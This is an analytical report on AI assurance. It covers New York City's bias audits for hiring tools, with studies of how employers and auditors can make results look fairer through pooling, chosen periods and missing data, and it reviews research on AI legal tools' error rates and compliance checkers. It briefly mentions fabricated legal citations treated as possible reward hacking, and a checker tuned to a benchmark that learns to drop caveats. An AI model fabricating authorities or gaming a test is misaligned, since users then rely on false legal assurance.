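Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, argued that without an agreed definition of an AI audit, outsiders can hardly verify a claim that a system has been audited, and that such claims may make harm worse. They surveyed 152 people, 56 of whom had taken part in an AI audit. Only 7% of the auditors used a standardised framework and set of tools. Of 43 auditors asked for a link to their work, seven supplied documentation and four supplied results, and several said that confidentiality agreements with clients stopped them. Clients were also free to ignore the audits they had paid for, and 80% of the auditors had recommended changes that the client never made.

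One example is HireVue, which sells software for screening job candidates. It hired an outside firm to audit its product, and critics accused it of misrepresenting the findings while it kept the final report behind a non-disclosure agreement. Pymetrics, another hiring software company, also paid for an audit, but the academics who did it published their methods and results. Critics still objected when the company called the audit "third-party", because it had funded the work and its employees were co-authors.

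Costanza-Chock and colleagues reserve "third-party" for auditors who have no contract with the company, which excludes any auditor the company pays, however careful. But accountants treat a paid outsider as independent if the outsider follows certain rules. Much of the argument about the assurance market depends on whether such rules exist for AI and whether anybody enforces them.

### New York City's bias audit law

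New York City has already tried making companies buy such audits. The New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which took effect in July 2023, allows an employer to use an automated tool to screen candidates only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. The law defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor". The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool. The penalty is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

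The central calculation is the impact ratio. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the selection rates are 50% and 40%, and dividing the lower rate by the higher gives women an impact ratio of 0.8. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has still complied with it. But anyone suing the employer under other discrimination laws can use that ratio as evidence.

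The employer largely decides whether the law applies. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same CV-ranking software and have different duties. ION Analytics' *NYC AI Audit Law* quotes a lawyer whose clients put their audits aside after the city settled this wording in April 2023, because they judged that people were sufficiently involved in their decisions. The European Commission's guidance on CV ranking doesn't allow an exemption on those grounds.

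### What employers published

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched for the required documents in autumn 2023, as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates among 391 employers. Most of the employers were companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so the results are weak evidence about, for example, warehouses or restaurants.

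The researchers could not conclude that the other employers had broken the law. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool was out of scope. It might also have posted the audit somewhere hard to find, or withheld it after reading it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning the public can count the companies that comply but not the ones that don't. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

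If customers and applicants knew that a company had to publish an audit, they could treat a missing one as a bad sign. But there are several innocent explanations for a missing audit, so a company with a bad result can hide among companies that never needed an audit.

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, although auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, break the four-fifths rule. Several of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post the audit. Wright and colleagues couldn't prove that employers were suppressing bad results, but employers have a clear incentive to do so, because a discrimination case can cost much more than the theoretical maximum penalty, which they put at $547,500 a year.

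A later and larger collection complicates this account. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers all 116 audits its team could find up to November 2024, and 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. One low ratio is not rare, since each audit contains many, but plenty of companies evidently published unflattering numbers, so the simplest suppression story, that only clean audits reach the public, is wrong. It is still unknown whether the unpublished audits were worse on average.

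Some of the published audits were very poor. About 16% of the reports relied on test data instead of records of real applicants, and at least one audit used a random-number function to score imaginary applicants. Random scores come out roughly equal for every group, even if the tool scores real applicants unequally. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even where demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

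Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners about the law for the companion study, *Auditing Work*. Many had audited companies they already had a relationship with, and some early audits were done by another department of the employer. One auditor said that a firm acting in bad faith "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", though this auditor and others said they would never do so.

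### How accurate numbers can mislead

An auditor doesn't need to get any sums wrong to produce a misleading audit. The city's rules let auditors pool data from different jobs and different employers, and pooling can hide large differences. In this invented example, the tool disadvantages group A in warehouse jobs and group B in office jobs:

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
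|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse jobs | 60 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 0.75 |
| Office jobs | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Both together | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

The pooled audit gives a perfect result, but each kind of job fails the four-fifths rule when tested separately. In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, Dunham (2026) reports evidence of this problem from a Stanford study, in which hiring tools could pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role.

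A company can also get a better result by choosing which period to audit. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules allow an audit to leave out some historical data, such as particular time periods, so long as it discloses the choice. Suppose a tool really selects 40% of one group and 30% of another, a ratio of 0.75, and 200 people from each group apply every quarter. By chance alone, the observed ratio will reach 0.8 in about a third of quarters. A company that can choose among four quarters has roughly a 79% chance of finding at least one it can publish.

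Missing data leaves even more room. Suppose that the tool in the example of 100 men and 100 women also scored 50 applicants whose sex nobody recorded. If all 50 were women and none advanced, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 150, and their impact ratio 0.53. If all of them advanced instead, the ratio would be 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of audits lacked race or sex data for some applicants. When they calculated such bounds for the audits that disclosed how many applicants lacked data, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that this is the extreme case. The share fell to 28% when they assumed that the unrecorded applicants had the same mix as the rest.

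### Weak enforcement, and what has changed

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mostly in response to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller found it "ineffective". According to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a company blog post, the department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17. The department had received two complaints in two years, but applicants can hardly complain about a tool if they don't know it scored them.

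These figures suggest that payment alone does not explain poor assessments, since an independent assessor may also fail to look closely. The department took no money from the employers it reviewed, and it still missed nearly all of the problems that the state's auditors found.

The department has since promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI has an interest in stricter enforcement because it produced a fifth of the audit reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection. The department also has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November law firm alert, describes a larger budget, more staff and a focus that includes algorithmic decision-making, and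 advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) described Levine's AI strategy as emphasising the enforcement of existing laws. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how these tools affect employees.

Tougher enforcement will probably lead to more published audits. It won't by itself make them more informative, because employers will still choose and pay their auditors, and the auditors will still have wide discretion over the data.

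### Financial audit also runs on client money

Companies have paid for their own financial audits for more than a century, and investors, lenders and tax authorities still rely on them, so client payment alone can't make assurance worthless. Defenders of an AI assurance market argue that the market is young and needs institutions like those that grew up around accounting.

Three of these matter most. Detailed standards govern both the accounts and the audit, so a second auditor can judge whether the first did the job properly. A public body inspects audit firms. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 set one up after the Enron and WorldCom frauds. And investors who lose money can sue the auditor. Sarbanes-Oxley also bars auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Two of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed contrasted this with New York,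 where some firms combine bias audits with legal advice or help fixing the tool.

Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, compared audit systems in finance, environmental regulation and health. They found that the systems differ greatly in design and concluded that audits are unlikely to make AI companies accountable without sustained work on the surrounding institutions. Critics can use this conclusion to argue that AI audits lack those institutions, though defenders can reply that the institutions can be built.

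Before 2008, banks that packaged mortgages into securities paid agencies to rate them, and could switch to a rival agency if they expected a better grade there. Many securities with the top rating later lost much of their value. *AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers*, an opinion post on a forum that the European Commission hosts, compares this system with the market for AI governance tools. It argues that in both, the assessed party pays for the verdict and supplies much of the information behind it, while regulators treat the result as a substitute for their own judgment.

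| | Financial audit of US listed companies | Credit ratings before 2008 | Local Law 144 bias audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The audited company | The issuer of the security | The employer or the software vendor |
| Standard for the work | Detailed and public | Each agency's own models | A fixed ratio, with wide choice of data |
| Inspection of assessors | A public board, since 2002 | Very little | None under the law |
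| Can the client bury a bad result? | Hardly, since it must file audited accounts | Often, by using another agency | Often, since outsiders can't tell who is covered |

Bias audits resemble the ratings more than the accounts. But the agencies' models were also wrong, which weakens the comparison. They underestimated the chance that house prices would fall across the whole country at once, and an agency with no commercial pressure could have made the same mistake. Agencies had also charged issuers for ratings of ordinary corporate bonds since the 1970s, with a much better record. The crisis is evidence that bad incentives and bad models are dangerous together, but it is hard to tell from it how much harm either would have done alone.

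### What automation changes

Automation has not removed the problems in New York's audits. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software that their audit firm, Eticas, built to streamline compliance with Local Law 144. The difficulties they list include data requirements, data reliability and the choice of metrics. Software can calculate the ratios an audit requires, but it can't detect whether a client has left out a quarter with unfavorable results.

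A detailed risk-management file used to take weeks to write. A customer who received one had some reason to think the company had done the work it described, because faking the file took nearly as much effort as doing part of that work. Language models can now produce such files with almost no effort, and the graders in AIReg-Bench generally found its fictional, model-written excerpts realistic.

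A good compliance file is weaker evidence that a company is careful when careless companies can easily produce one too. Suppose, using invented percentages, that half of all companies manage their risks properly and 95% of those can produce a good file. If only 20% of the careless companies can do the same, a company with a good file has an 83% chance of being careful (0.95 out of 1.15). If language models raise that 20% to 90%, the chance falls to 51%, barely above the 50% a reader would assume without the file. Readers lose this information even if no document contains an error. Careful companies are also worse off, because their genuine files no longer set them apart.

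Easily produced documents can also overwhelm a reader. A customer's procurement officer who used to get ten pages may now get 200, with the weak bias test on page 140. The forum post describes a chain where a governance platform produces a clean report, the company presents it as due diligence and the regulator accepts it, leaving everyone with "a paper trail" that nobody has checked against the facts. It gives no example of a regulator accepting such a report, so this is a warning about where the market may go.

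Automation also makes checking easier. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours over more than a year finding bias audits and copying out their tables, and an agent could now do much of that work. A customer could use its own model to read all 200 pages and request the missing test. But the company controls its records. Its software can write the file today, and the customer's software can check it only against whatever the company agrees to share.

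### Telling a market failure from an accuracy failure

Someone who finds a false pass can't tell from the report alone whether the tool misjudged the evidence or was given bad evidence. Re-performance, which means repeating the assessment independently, can separate the two. A specialist first judges the same inputs that the tool received. If the specialist finds a breach in them, the tool was inaccurate. If the specialist agrees with the pass, they collect the inputs again from the company's own systems, choosing the questions, the data and the period themselves. A breach that appears only then points to what the company chose to submit, though that choice need not have been dishonest.

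An excess of passes is weak evidence that the paid market is at fault. A market that favours the paying party should produce too many passes, but an inaccurate tool can do the same instead of erring in both directions. Several models in AIReg-Bench were lenient even though nobody was paying for a good score. A complete log of companies' assessments, including discarded ones, would be better evidence. If the discarded results are much worse than the published ones, selective publication is causing the false assurance. For bias audits, an unusual cluster of ratios just above 0.8 would also suggest that someone had adjusted the data to clear the threshold.

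The evidence from New York strongly supports some parts of the market argument, but only weakly supports the claim that payment compromises auditors. The required calculation is little more than a division, so most of the problems there came from scope, data and publication, and a better tool would have fixed few of them. But the law itself let employers judge whether it covered them, and the city barely enforced it. Only two of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed said that the fee might threaten an auditor's independence. Research on pollution is more relevant to this concern. Wright and colleagues cite studies that found fabricated data from regulated firms and from their third-party auditors.

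An experiment could test the effect of payment. Researchers would have the same kind of assessor examine similar AI products with the same tool. For a randomly chosen half of the products, the company would select and pay the assessor, and for the other half a common fund would assign and pay one. If the company-paid assessors passed many more systems that a repeat assessment later found in breach, the fee would be the cause. If both groups of assessors missed about the same number of breaches, changing who pays would not help, and the money would be better spent on the tool or on training its users.

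## How often AI gets the law wrong

The more often AI gets the law wrong, the more a customer should worry about the tool as well as the company that ordered the assessment. Published error rates range from about 1% to more than 90%. Most of that spread comes from differences in what researchers counted as an error, which denominator they used and which models they tested, so a customer can learn very little from a single percentage.

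### Five kinds of legal error

Suppose the CV company asks a chatbot about its ranking product. The answer could go wrong in five ways. The examples are invented.

| Error | Example | What a reader needs to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated authority | It cites a Court of Justice ruling on Article 10, which no court has interpreted | A search for the ruling |
| Real authority that does not support the claim | It correctly calls the product high-risk but cites Article 50, which covers transparency | A look at Article 50 |
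| Misstated rule | It says any system is exempt if a person can override it | A careful reading of Article 6(3) |
| Wrong application | It states the Article 6(3) exemption accurately, then applies it to the ranking tool | Knowledge of both the law and the product |
| Omission | It lists the duties correctly but never asks about the date of first sale | Prior knowledge that Article 111(2) exists |

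Fabricated cases get the most press because courts have sanctioned lawyers who filed them, but they are the easiest errors to catch. Omissions are probably the hardest, because nothing on the page is false. Li and colleagues count oversimplification as a form of hallucination because an answer that drops an important condition can look clear and complete.

Studies differ in what they count as an error. In *Hallucination-Free?*, a study of commercial legal research tools, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) call a response a hallucination if it contains a false statement or wrongly claims that a source supports it. They mark an incomplete but accurate answer as correct, so their rates leave out most omissions. Some vendors used a much narrower definition. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, which Magesh and colleagues argue was true only in the sense that the links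 led to real documents. They consider a real case that doesn't support the claim potentially more dangerous than an invented one, because the reader has to open and understand the case to notice the problem.

### What the percentage is a percentage of

Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight systems that search a body of law before answering. They split each answer into separate factual claims and checked every claim. On 149 questions about the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, GPT-5 with a keyword search made about 18 claims per answer. Its error rate depends on the method of counting:

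| What counts as an error | Share of claims | Share of answers with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that the evidence contradicts or does not support | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| Claims that the evidence contradicts | 0.9% | 10.7% |

The 0.9% and 20.1% rates describe the same answers, so a salesperson could quote the first and a critic the second. The lower row deserves some caution because, for several other systems, the paper reports a higher rate of contradicted claims than of contradicted and unsupported claims together, which is impossible under its own definitions.

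The share of faulty answers is the more useful figure for a compliance assessment, because one wrong claim can change the verdict. But an answer with one unsupported claim counts the same as one that is wrong throughout, and half of GPT-5's 30 faulty answers contained only one such claim.

Estimates of how often models fabricate legal citations depend on how unverifiable citations are counted. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) checked 16,263 legal citations produced by models, some in response to prompts that called for citations. It confirmed 59.3% as real and could not verify 9.4%, which leaves about 31% fabricated. Its main analysis does not count the unverifiable citations as fabricated. If all of them were fake, the rate would be about 41%.

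### Chatbots and legal research tools in 2024

*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) reports the highest well-known error rates. The study tested four general-purpose models with more than 800,000 questions about American federal court cases, using 5,000 cases drawn at random from each of the three levels of court. The 14 tasks ranged from naming the judge who wrote an opinion to judging whether two precedents agreed. On the nine tasks where a database held the right answer, error rates ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2.

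For the other five tasks, the researchers asked each question twice and counted contradictions, since two contradictory answers can't both be right. This method gives a minimum error rate, because a model can make the same mistake twice. They counted refusals as correct behaviour, but the models rarely refused.

The rates measure how poorly those models recalled randomly chosen cases, many of them obscure, without looking anything up. The models did better on recent and prominent cases. Statutes also seem easier for models than case law. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) found errors in 66.9% of the models' references to precedents but only 14.8% of their references to statutes. Exact case citations are harder still. In *LegalCiteBench* (2026), models had to recall a case's volume, reporter and page number without searching, and the best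 scored under 7 out of 100. All but one gave a specific but wrong authority more than 94% of the time. The AI Act is a single public statute with almost no case law, so these figures probably overstate how often a chatbot would get it wrong.

Legal publishers promised that retrieval would solve the problem. To test this, Magesh and colleagues put 202 questions to three commercial tools between March and May 2024. They registered the questions in advance so that they could not select the ones that made the tools look bad. Eighty were general research questions, 70 concerned recent changes or differences between jurisdictions, 30 asked for simple facts, and 22 rested on a false premise. The researchers marked every answer by hand. Another marker, working only from the written criteria, re-marked 48 answers and agreed on 85.4% of them.

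| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

The last column is calculated from the others. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI have the same overall error rate, but Ask Practical Law AI's rate is low largely because it often refused to answer or gave no sources. Its complete answers were wrong nearly half the time. Westlaw's tool wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words, and longer answers have more room for error.

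All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without retrieval, but their mistakes were often basic, such as reporting the opposite of what a court had decided. Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software was suppressing citations to overruled cases, which would hide the source when a reader most needs to check it.

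### New York City's MyCity chatbot

In October 2023 New York City launched a chatbot for business owners on its MyCity website, using Microsoft's AI services. The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, reported in March 2024 that the chatbot told users that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, that landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers, and that shops could refuse cash. City or state law generally forbids all three.

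The chatbot misstated rules, so a business owner could not have caught the errors by checking whether a cited case existed. Owners also had good reason to trust the answers because they appeared on an official city site. The city strengthened its warnings and kept the chatbot online. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said he would shut it down to save money. The Markup's reporters chose which questions to ask, so their findings show that the chatbot made serious errors but not how often it made them.

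### Legal research tools in 2025 and 2026

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) is the most favourable to AI of the later tests. In July 2025 Vals, an American company that evaluates AI systems, put 200 research questions from large law firms to three specialist legal tools, ChatGPT and a group of practising lawyers. The lawyers could use any resource except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians scored the answers without knowing who or what had written them.

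The specialist tools scored 78% to 81% for accuracy and ChatGPT scored 80%. On the overall score, which also covered the quality of sources and presentation, the AI products got 74% to 78% and the lawyers got 69%. The specialist tools' main advantage over ChatGPT was in citing relevant and valid sources, where they scored six points higher on average. The AI products and the lawyers had similar weaknesses. Scores fell by 14 points on average when a question involved the law of more than one jurisdiction, which is a concern for companies that sell across borders.

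The lawyers may have lost marks for giving shorter answers, because marks were awarded for every element of a model answer. Vals also let vendors withdraw before publication, and Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that all the market leaders were missing. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025), at least one major vendor took part and then chose to keep its results private. The market as a whole may therefore look better in the published scores than it is, just as New York's employers may look fairer than they are when bias audits go unpublished.

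*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), by a Stanford team, has since tested the market leaders on a task closer to compliance, checking whether a particular rule exists in a particular place. It used 1,647 yes/no questions about unemployment insurance law in the American states. Lawyers at the US Department of Labor had already compiled the answers, which takes a team more than six months each year. Westlaw's survey tool was right 58% of the time and the one in Lexis+ AI 64%, compared with 50% for answering yes to every question.

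Westlaw's tool found 91% of the rules that existed but also reported 596 that, according to the answer key, did not. For example, it mistook laws on deducting child support from benefits for laws on recovering overpaid food stamps. Lexis's tool reported few false rules but found only 29% of the real ones. In a compliance checker, reporting nonexistent rules would cause false alarms, and missing real ones would cause false passes. Lexis was also inconsistent, changing 12 of 24 answers when the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of all fifty.

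*Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) followed eight ChatGPT models from late 2023 to late 2025 and found no consistent fall in the rate of invented legal citations as the models became stronger. It also planted errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs to test whether models could find the errors. GPT-5, with access to legal databases, caught 83.2% of the passages that misrepresented what a source said, but only 52.8% of the wrong page references.

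Questions with a false premise remain difficult too. In one example from Das and colleagues, the question is how the GDPR makes companies submit their assessments to a public registry, which the GDPR does not require. A legal expert outside the team wrote 142 new questions to check the main results. On the 26 GDPR questions with a false premise, GPT-5 with keyword search gave an answer with an unsupported claim 31% of the time, compared with 16% on general research questions. This matters for compliance because a founder who has misunderstood the Act will build the misunderstanding into the question.

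### The 2026 EU AI Act Q&A Challenge

The most direct evidence on AI Act advice comes from the challenge that Virgolin and Haszprunar report. They wrote its 110 open-ended questions mostly by hand. Each question has a model answer, up to five criteria that a correct answer must meet, and the articles or annexes that the answer should cite. One author wrote these and a second reviewed them. Entrants saw three sample questions but none of the 110.

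The organisers contacted about 50 companies, laboratories and individuals, and five entered. The organisers added three baselines: GPT-5.5 with web search, GPT-5.5 with a simple retrieval system that fetched five excerpts, and an unnamed search-based model from early 2025. The table gives the main scores for single questions and the share fully correct after a challenge from the user.

| System | Questions fully right | Fully right after pushback | Exact references found | Answer brevity | Speed |
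|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ansvar AI | 90.3% | 87.0% | 95.7% | 77.3 | 88.1 |
| GPT-5.5 with retrieval (baseline) | 89.4% | 89.1% | 90.5% | 67.2 | 93.3 |
| Pharos Labs | 89.1% | 86.4% | 93.9% | 83.1 | 94.4 |
| GPT-5.5 with web search (baseline) | 89.1% | 84.8% | 89.7% | 67.9 | 81.8 |
| Antifragile AI | 81.2% | 80.0% | 70.8% | 51.9 | 87.6 |
| Anonymous company | 80.6% | 85.2% | 67.7% | 39.6 | 50.3 |
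| Search-based model (baseline) | 70.9% | 76.7% | 53.6% | 51.1 | 95.3 |
| Anonymous university lab | 62.7% | 61.8% | 66.0% | 74.1 | 15.9 |

Two specialist products, Pharos Labs (the winner) and Ansvar AI, beat every baseline overall. But the overall score combines eight measures, and only two of them measure whether the answer is right. Three others assess references, and the rest assess brevity, tone and speed. The speed score drops by one point for each second of waiting. The organisers multiply the eight scores and take the eighth root, so one very low score sharply lowers the overall score.

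Pharos Labs scores about 92 on single questions by that formula, and GPT-5.5 with retrieval scores about 84. Without speed and the two brevity measures, both score about 94.7. The specialist product's answers were shorter and cited fewer irrelevant articles, which is worth paying for, but they were no more likely to be right. With only 110 questions, a score near 90% has a margin of error of about six points, so the top four systems are effectively tied on correctness.

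The weaker systems were much worse at citing the exact paragraph than at finding the right article. The search-based model found 83% of the expected articles and annexes, but only 53.6% when it also had to give the right paragraph. A single article of the AI Act can contain both a rule and its exception, so a reader referred only to "Article 6" still has to work out which paragraph applies.

Averaged over all eight systems, 31% of answers to the 18 questions that the organisers rated hard failed at least one criterion, compared with about 16% of answers to the rest. That average includes the weakest entrants, so the best systems' rate is probably lower. Hard questions had more criteria, 3.7 on average against 1.8 for the easy ones, but the failure rate per criterion was almost the same for both, at about 13%. As in the GDPR test, longer answers to complicated questions offer more chances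 for error.

In a second round, each system received a scripted conversation about the Act and then the question. After it answered, the simulated user replied that the answer might contain hallucinations and asked again. Only the final answer counted. The top-scoring systems lost a few points at most, and two weaker systems improved, apparently because the challenge prompted them to reconsider. This is encouraging, but the simulated user never argued for a particular result, as a founder might by insisting that her product isn't high-risk.

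GPT-5.4 judged whether each answer met each criterion, and a human reviewer agreed with all 50 of its decisions in a sample. Only 35 of those concerned correctness, so its error rate on correctness could still be up to about 8%. GPT-5.4 also comes from the same company as the model behind two of the baselines, which might have helped their scores.

A larger gap is that the judge checked only for the required points. An answer that met all its criteria could still count as fully right even if it included an invented exemption. So at most 89% to 90% of the answers were free of errors, at least by this answer key.

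The German regulatory affairs company regenold ran the challenge, paid for all of it and employs its authors, so it gains from the publicity. It has published the code so that others can check the work. Entrants could hide their names after seeing their results, and the two that did so came last overall. Their scores stayed in the table, which is better than letting them withdraw.

### When the answer key is wrong

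Some of the failures in the challenge reflect how the answers were marked more than how well the systems performed. One question asked whether a system that structures information or removes duplicates for an Annex III use is high-risk. The criterion required a clear no, and the answers failed in 45 of 48 judgments, typically for saying "not necessarily". A similar question about detecting patterns in decisions produced 43 failures. Virgolin and Haszprunar accept that these results may partly reflect the annotator's preference for a decisive answer.

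The hedged answer may even be more legally accurate. The exemption for such systems does not apply if they profile people, as the organisers wrote in their own scripted conversation. A tool that removes duplicate CVs and also profiles the candidates would be high-risk. The two questions are worth only 1.8 points, but a checker tuned to pass this test would learn to drop an important caveat.

Most of the other common failures were real errors. In five of the ten questions that systems failed most often, the failures involved omissions. For example, many answers about using sensitive personal data to correct bias did not mention that data protection law still applies.

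An expert's answer key can also contain far more errors than this. When Afane and colleagues tested STARA, a research tool that some of them had helped build, it scored 83% against the Department of Labor's answers. They then checked the 181 rules it had apparently invented and found that 135 were real rules the government's lawyers had missed, which raised the score to 92%. That score is not directly comparable with Westlaw's 58% or Lexis's 64%, because they did not fully correct the commercial tools' scores. A partial check suggests that Westlaw would have gained little, since only 5 of its 47 apparent errors turned out to be right.

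The challenge's answers reflect the law on 1 May 2026, but testing ran until about mid-August, and the AI Omnibus took effect on 27 July. One question asks whether the Act fully applies to a high-risk system already on the market before 2 August 2026. The Omnibus moved that cut-off to December 2027 for Annex III systems. In August, an assistant that gave the new date would have been right about the law but could have been marked wrong, while one with an outdated database could have been marked right for giving the old date.

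Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026), in *NitiBench+*, checked 156,650 Thai court decisions and found that about half cite law that has since changed. None of the 53 legal benchmarks they reviewed, from 19 jurisdictions, grades whether a model relied on the right version of the law. In their own earlier benchmark, 2.3% of the citations in one set of questions were out of date after two years.

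Researchers gave 13 models the correct sections of law for each case, either as they stood when the court decided or as they stand today. Using the current law lowered scores out of 10 by an average of 0.25 when the section had been amended and 0.79 when it had been repealed. Amendments that changed only the wording did not lower scores, while those that changed the rule lowered them by 0.45. A test that checks only section numbers would miss most of this effect, because an amended section usually keeps its number, and so would a user who checks only that "Article 111(2)" exists.

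### The newest models

No published AI Act test seems to cover the newest models. The challenge's best baseline, GPT-5.5, came out in the second quarter of 2026, and the AIReg-Bench results on judging documents are older. The closest substitute is *NitiBench+*, which tested 33 models, including Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 and GPT-6.1, on questions taken from Thai court decisions. It graded their answers on the Thai bar examiners' scale, where an answer with the wrong verdict gets at most 4 out of 10 and one with the right verdict and good reasoning gets 7 or 8.

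The best model averaged 7.78 when it could search the law in force at the time. The 13 models in the experiment on versions, all weaker models that anyone can download, scored at most 5.8 even when given the correct sections. Akarajaradwong and colleagues conclude that applying the law to the facts remains the major challenge. A customer would find a mistake in applying the law harder to see than an invented citation. Thai court cases differ greatly from a start-up's questions about Annex III, so these scores can't be converted into an error rate for compliance advice.

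*From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes that legal AI tools change faster than evaluations of them appear, and that the studies it surveyed measured different tasks. A drop in the error rate from 58% in one study to 10% in another may reflect better models, easier questions or a different denominator.

A better test would put real firms' questions, including any misunderstandings in them, to the products those firms can buy. Two AI Act specialists would answer each question separately, settle their differences, and record the date of the law each answer reflects. They would also mark the questions on which the law is still open, so that "not necessarily" could be a correct answer. Markers would record the kind of error and whether it changed the verdict, because missing a duty harms a company more than reading a wrong paragraph number. Lawyers of the sort a small firm might hire would answer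 the same questions for comparison.

The test would also need to be larger, with roughly 460 questions in which the company does have the duty, to measure a false-pass rate of about 5% to within two points. Most of the cost would be the specialists' time. The challenge's code and questions are public, so someone could already take a cheaper first step by updating the answers for the Omnibus and running current models on the questions. The results would be less trustworthy with each new generation of models, since developers may train on public questions. *NitiBench+* keeps its 500 test questions secret for that reason.

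## What compliance checkers examine and what they leave out

Accuracy test questions include the facts, but in a real assessment somebody has to supply them. With most compliance checkers, that person is the user. Suppose the CV company's founder fills in a questionnaire that includes a question about profiling. She associates profiling with the police, so she ticks "no". She also ticks the box for systems that only do preparatory work, because recruiters make the final choice. A questionnaire that follows Article 6(3) exactly will then class her product as not high-risk. That result is wrong, even though every legal rule in the questionnaire is correct, because scoring people's suitability for a job from their personal data is profiling, and a system that profiles people can't use the exemption.

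### The 12 checkers and the six test cases

In September 2025, Tao and colleagues searched for compliance checkers much as a developer would, on Google, GitHub, LinkedIn and OpenAI's catalogue of customised ChatGPTs. They chose 12 tools and studied their free services, but not the legal advice or governance platforms that several of the makers also sell.

The researchers wrote fact sheets for six cases, each meant to fall under a different part of the Act. They used the fact sheets to answer eight questionnaires, which produced 48 reports.

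| Test case | Role of the company | Expected result | Sentences with a hedge, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion recognition in the workplace | Deployer | Banned | 67% |
| CV screening | Provider | High-risk | 49% |
| Online shop's chatbot | Deployer | Transparency duties | 68% |
| General-purpose model sold through an interface | Provider | Rules for general-purpose models | 59% |
| Email spam filter | Deployer | Almost no duties | 73% |
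| Model used only for research | Provider | Outside the Act | 73% |

None of the 48 reports came from the two tools that use AI, so much of the false assurance in this study comes from simplified versions of the law and self-reported answers, not from language models.

### Many labels, few duties

Tao and colleagues also recorded which of 18 articles each of the 12 tools covered in its questions or results. The table shows how many tools covered each of several main articles.

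| Subject | Branching questionnaires (6) | Fixed questionnaires (2) | Assistants (2) | Evidence analysers (2) | Total (12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bans and high-risk classification (Articles 5 and 6) | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Risk management, data, documentation, instructions, human oversight (9, 10, 11, 13 and 14, each) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Record-keeping (12) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (15) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
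| Provider duties (16) | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Deployer duties (26) | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Registration (49) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The six branching questionnaires, which include the European Commission's own, help users find out whether a product is banned or high-risk. None covers any of Articles 9 to 15, which contain the requirements for high-risk systems. The CV company would learn that its product is high-risk, but it would answer no questions about whether it had tested the product for bias.

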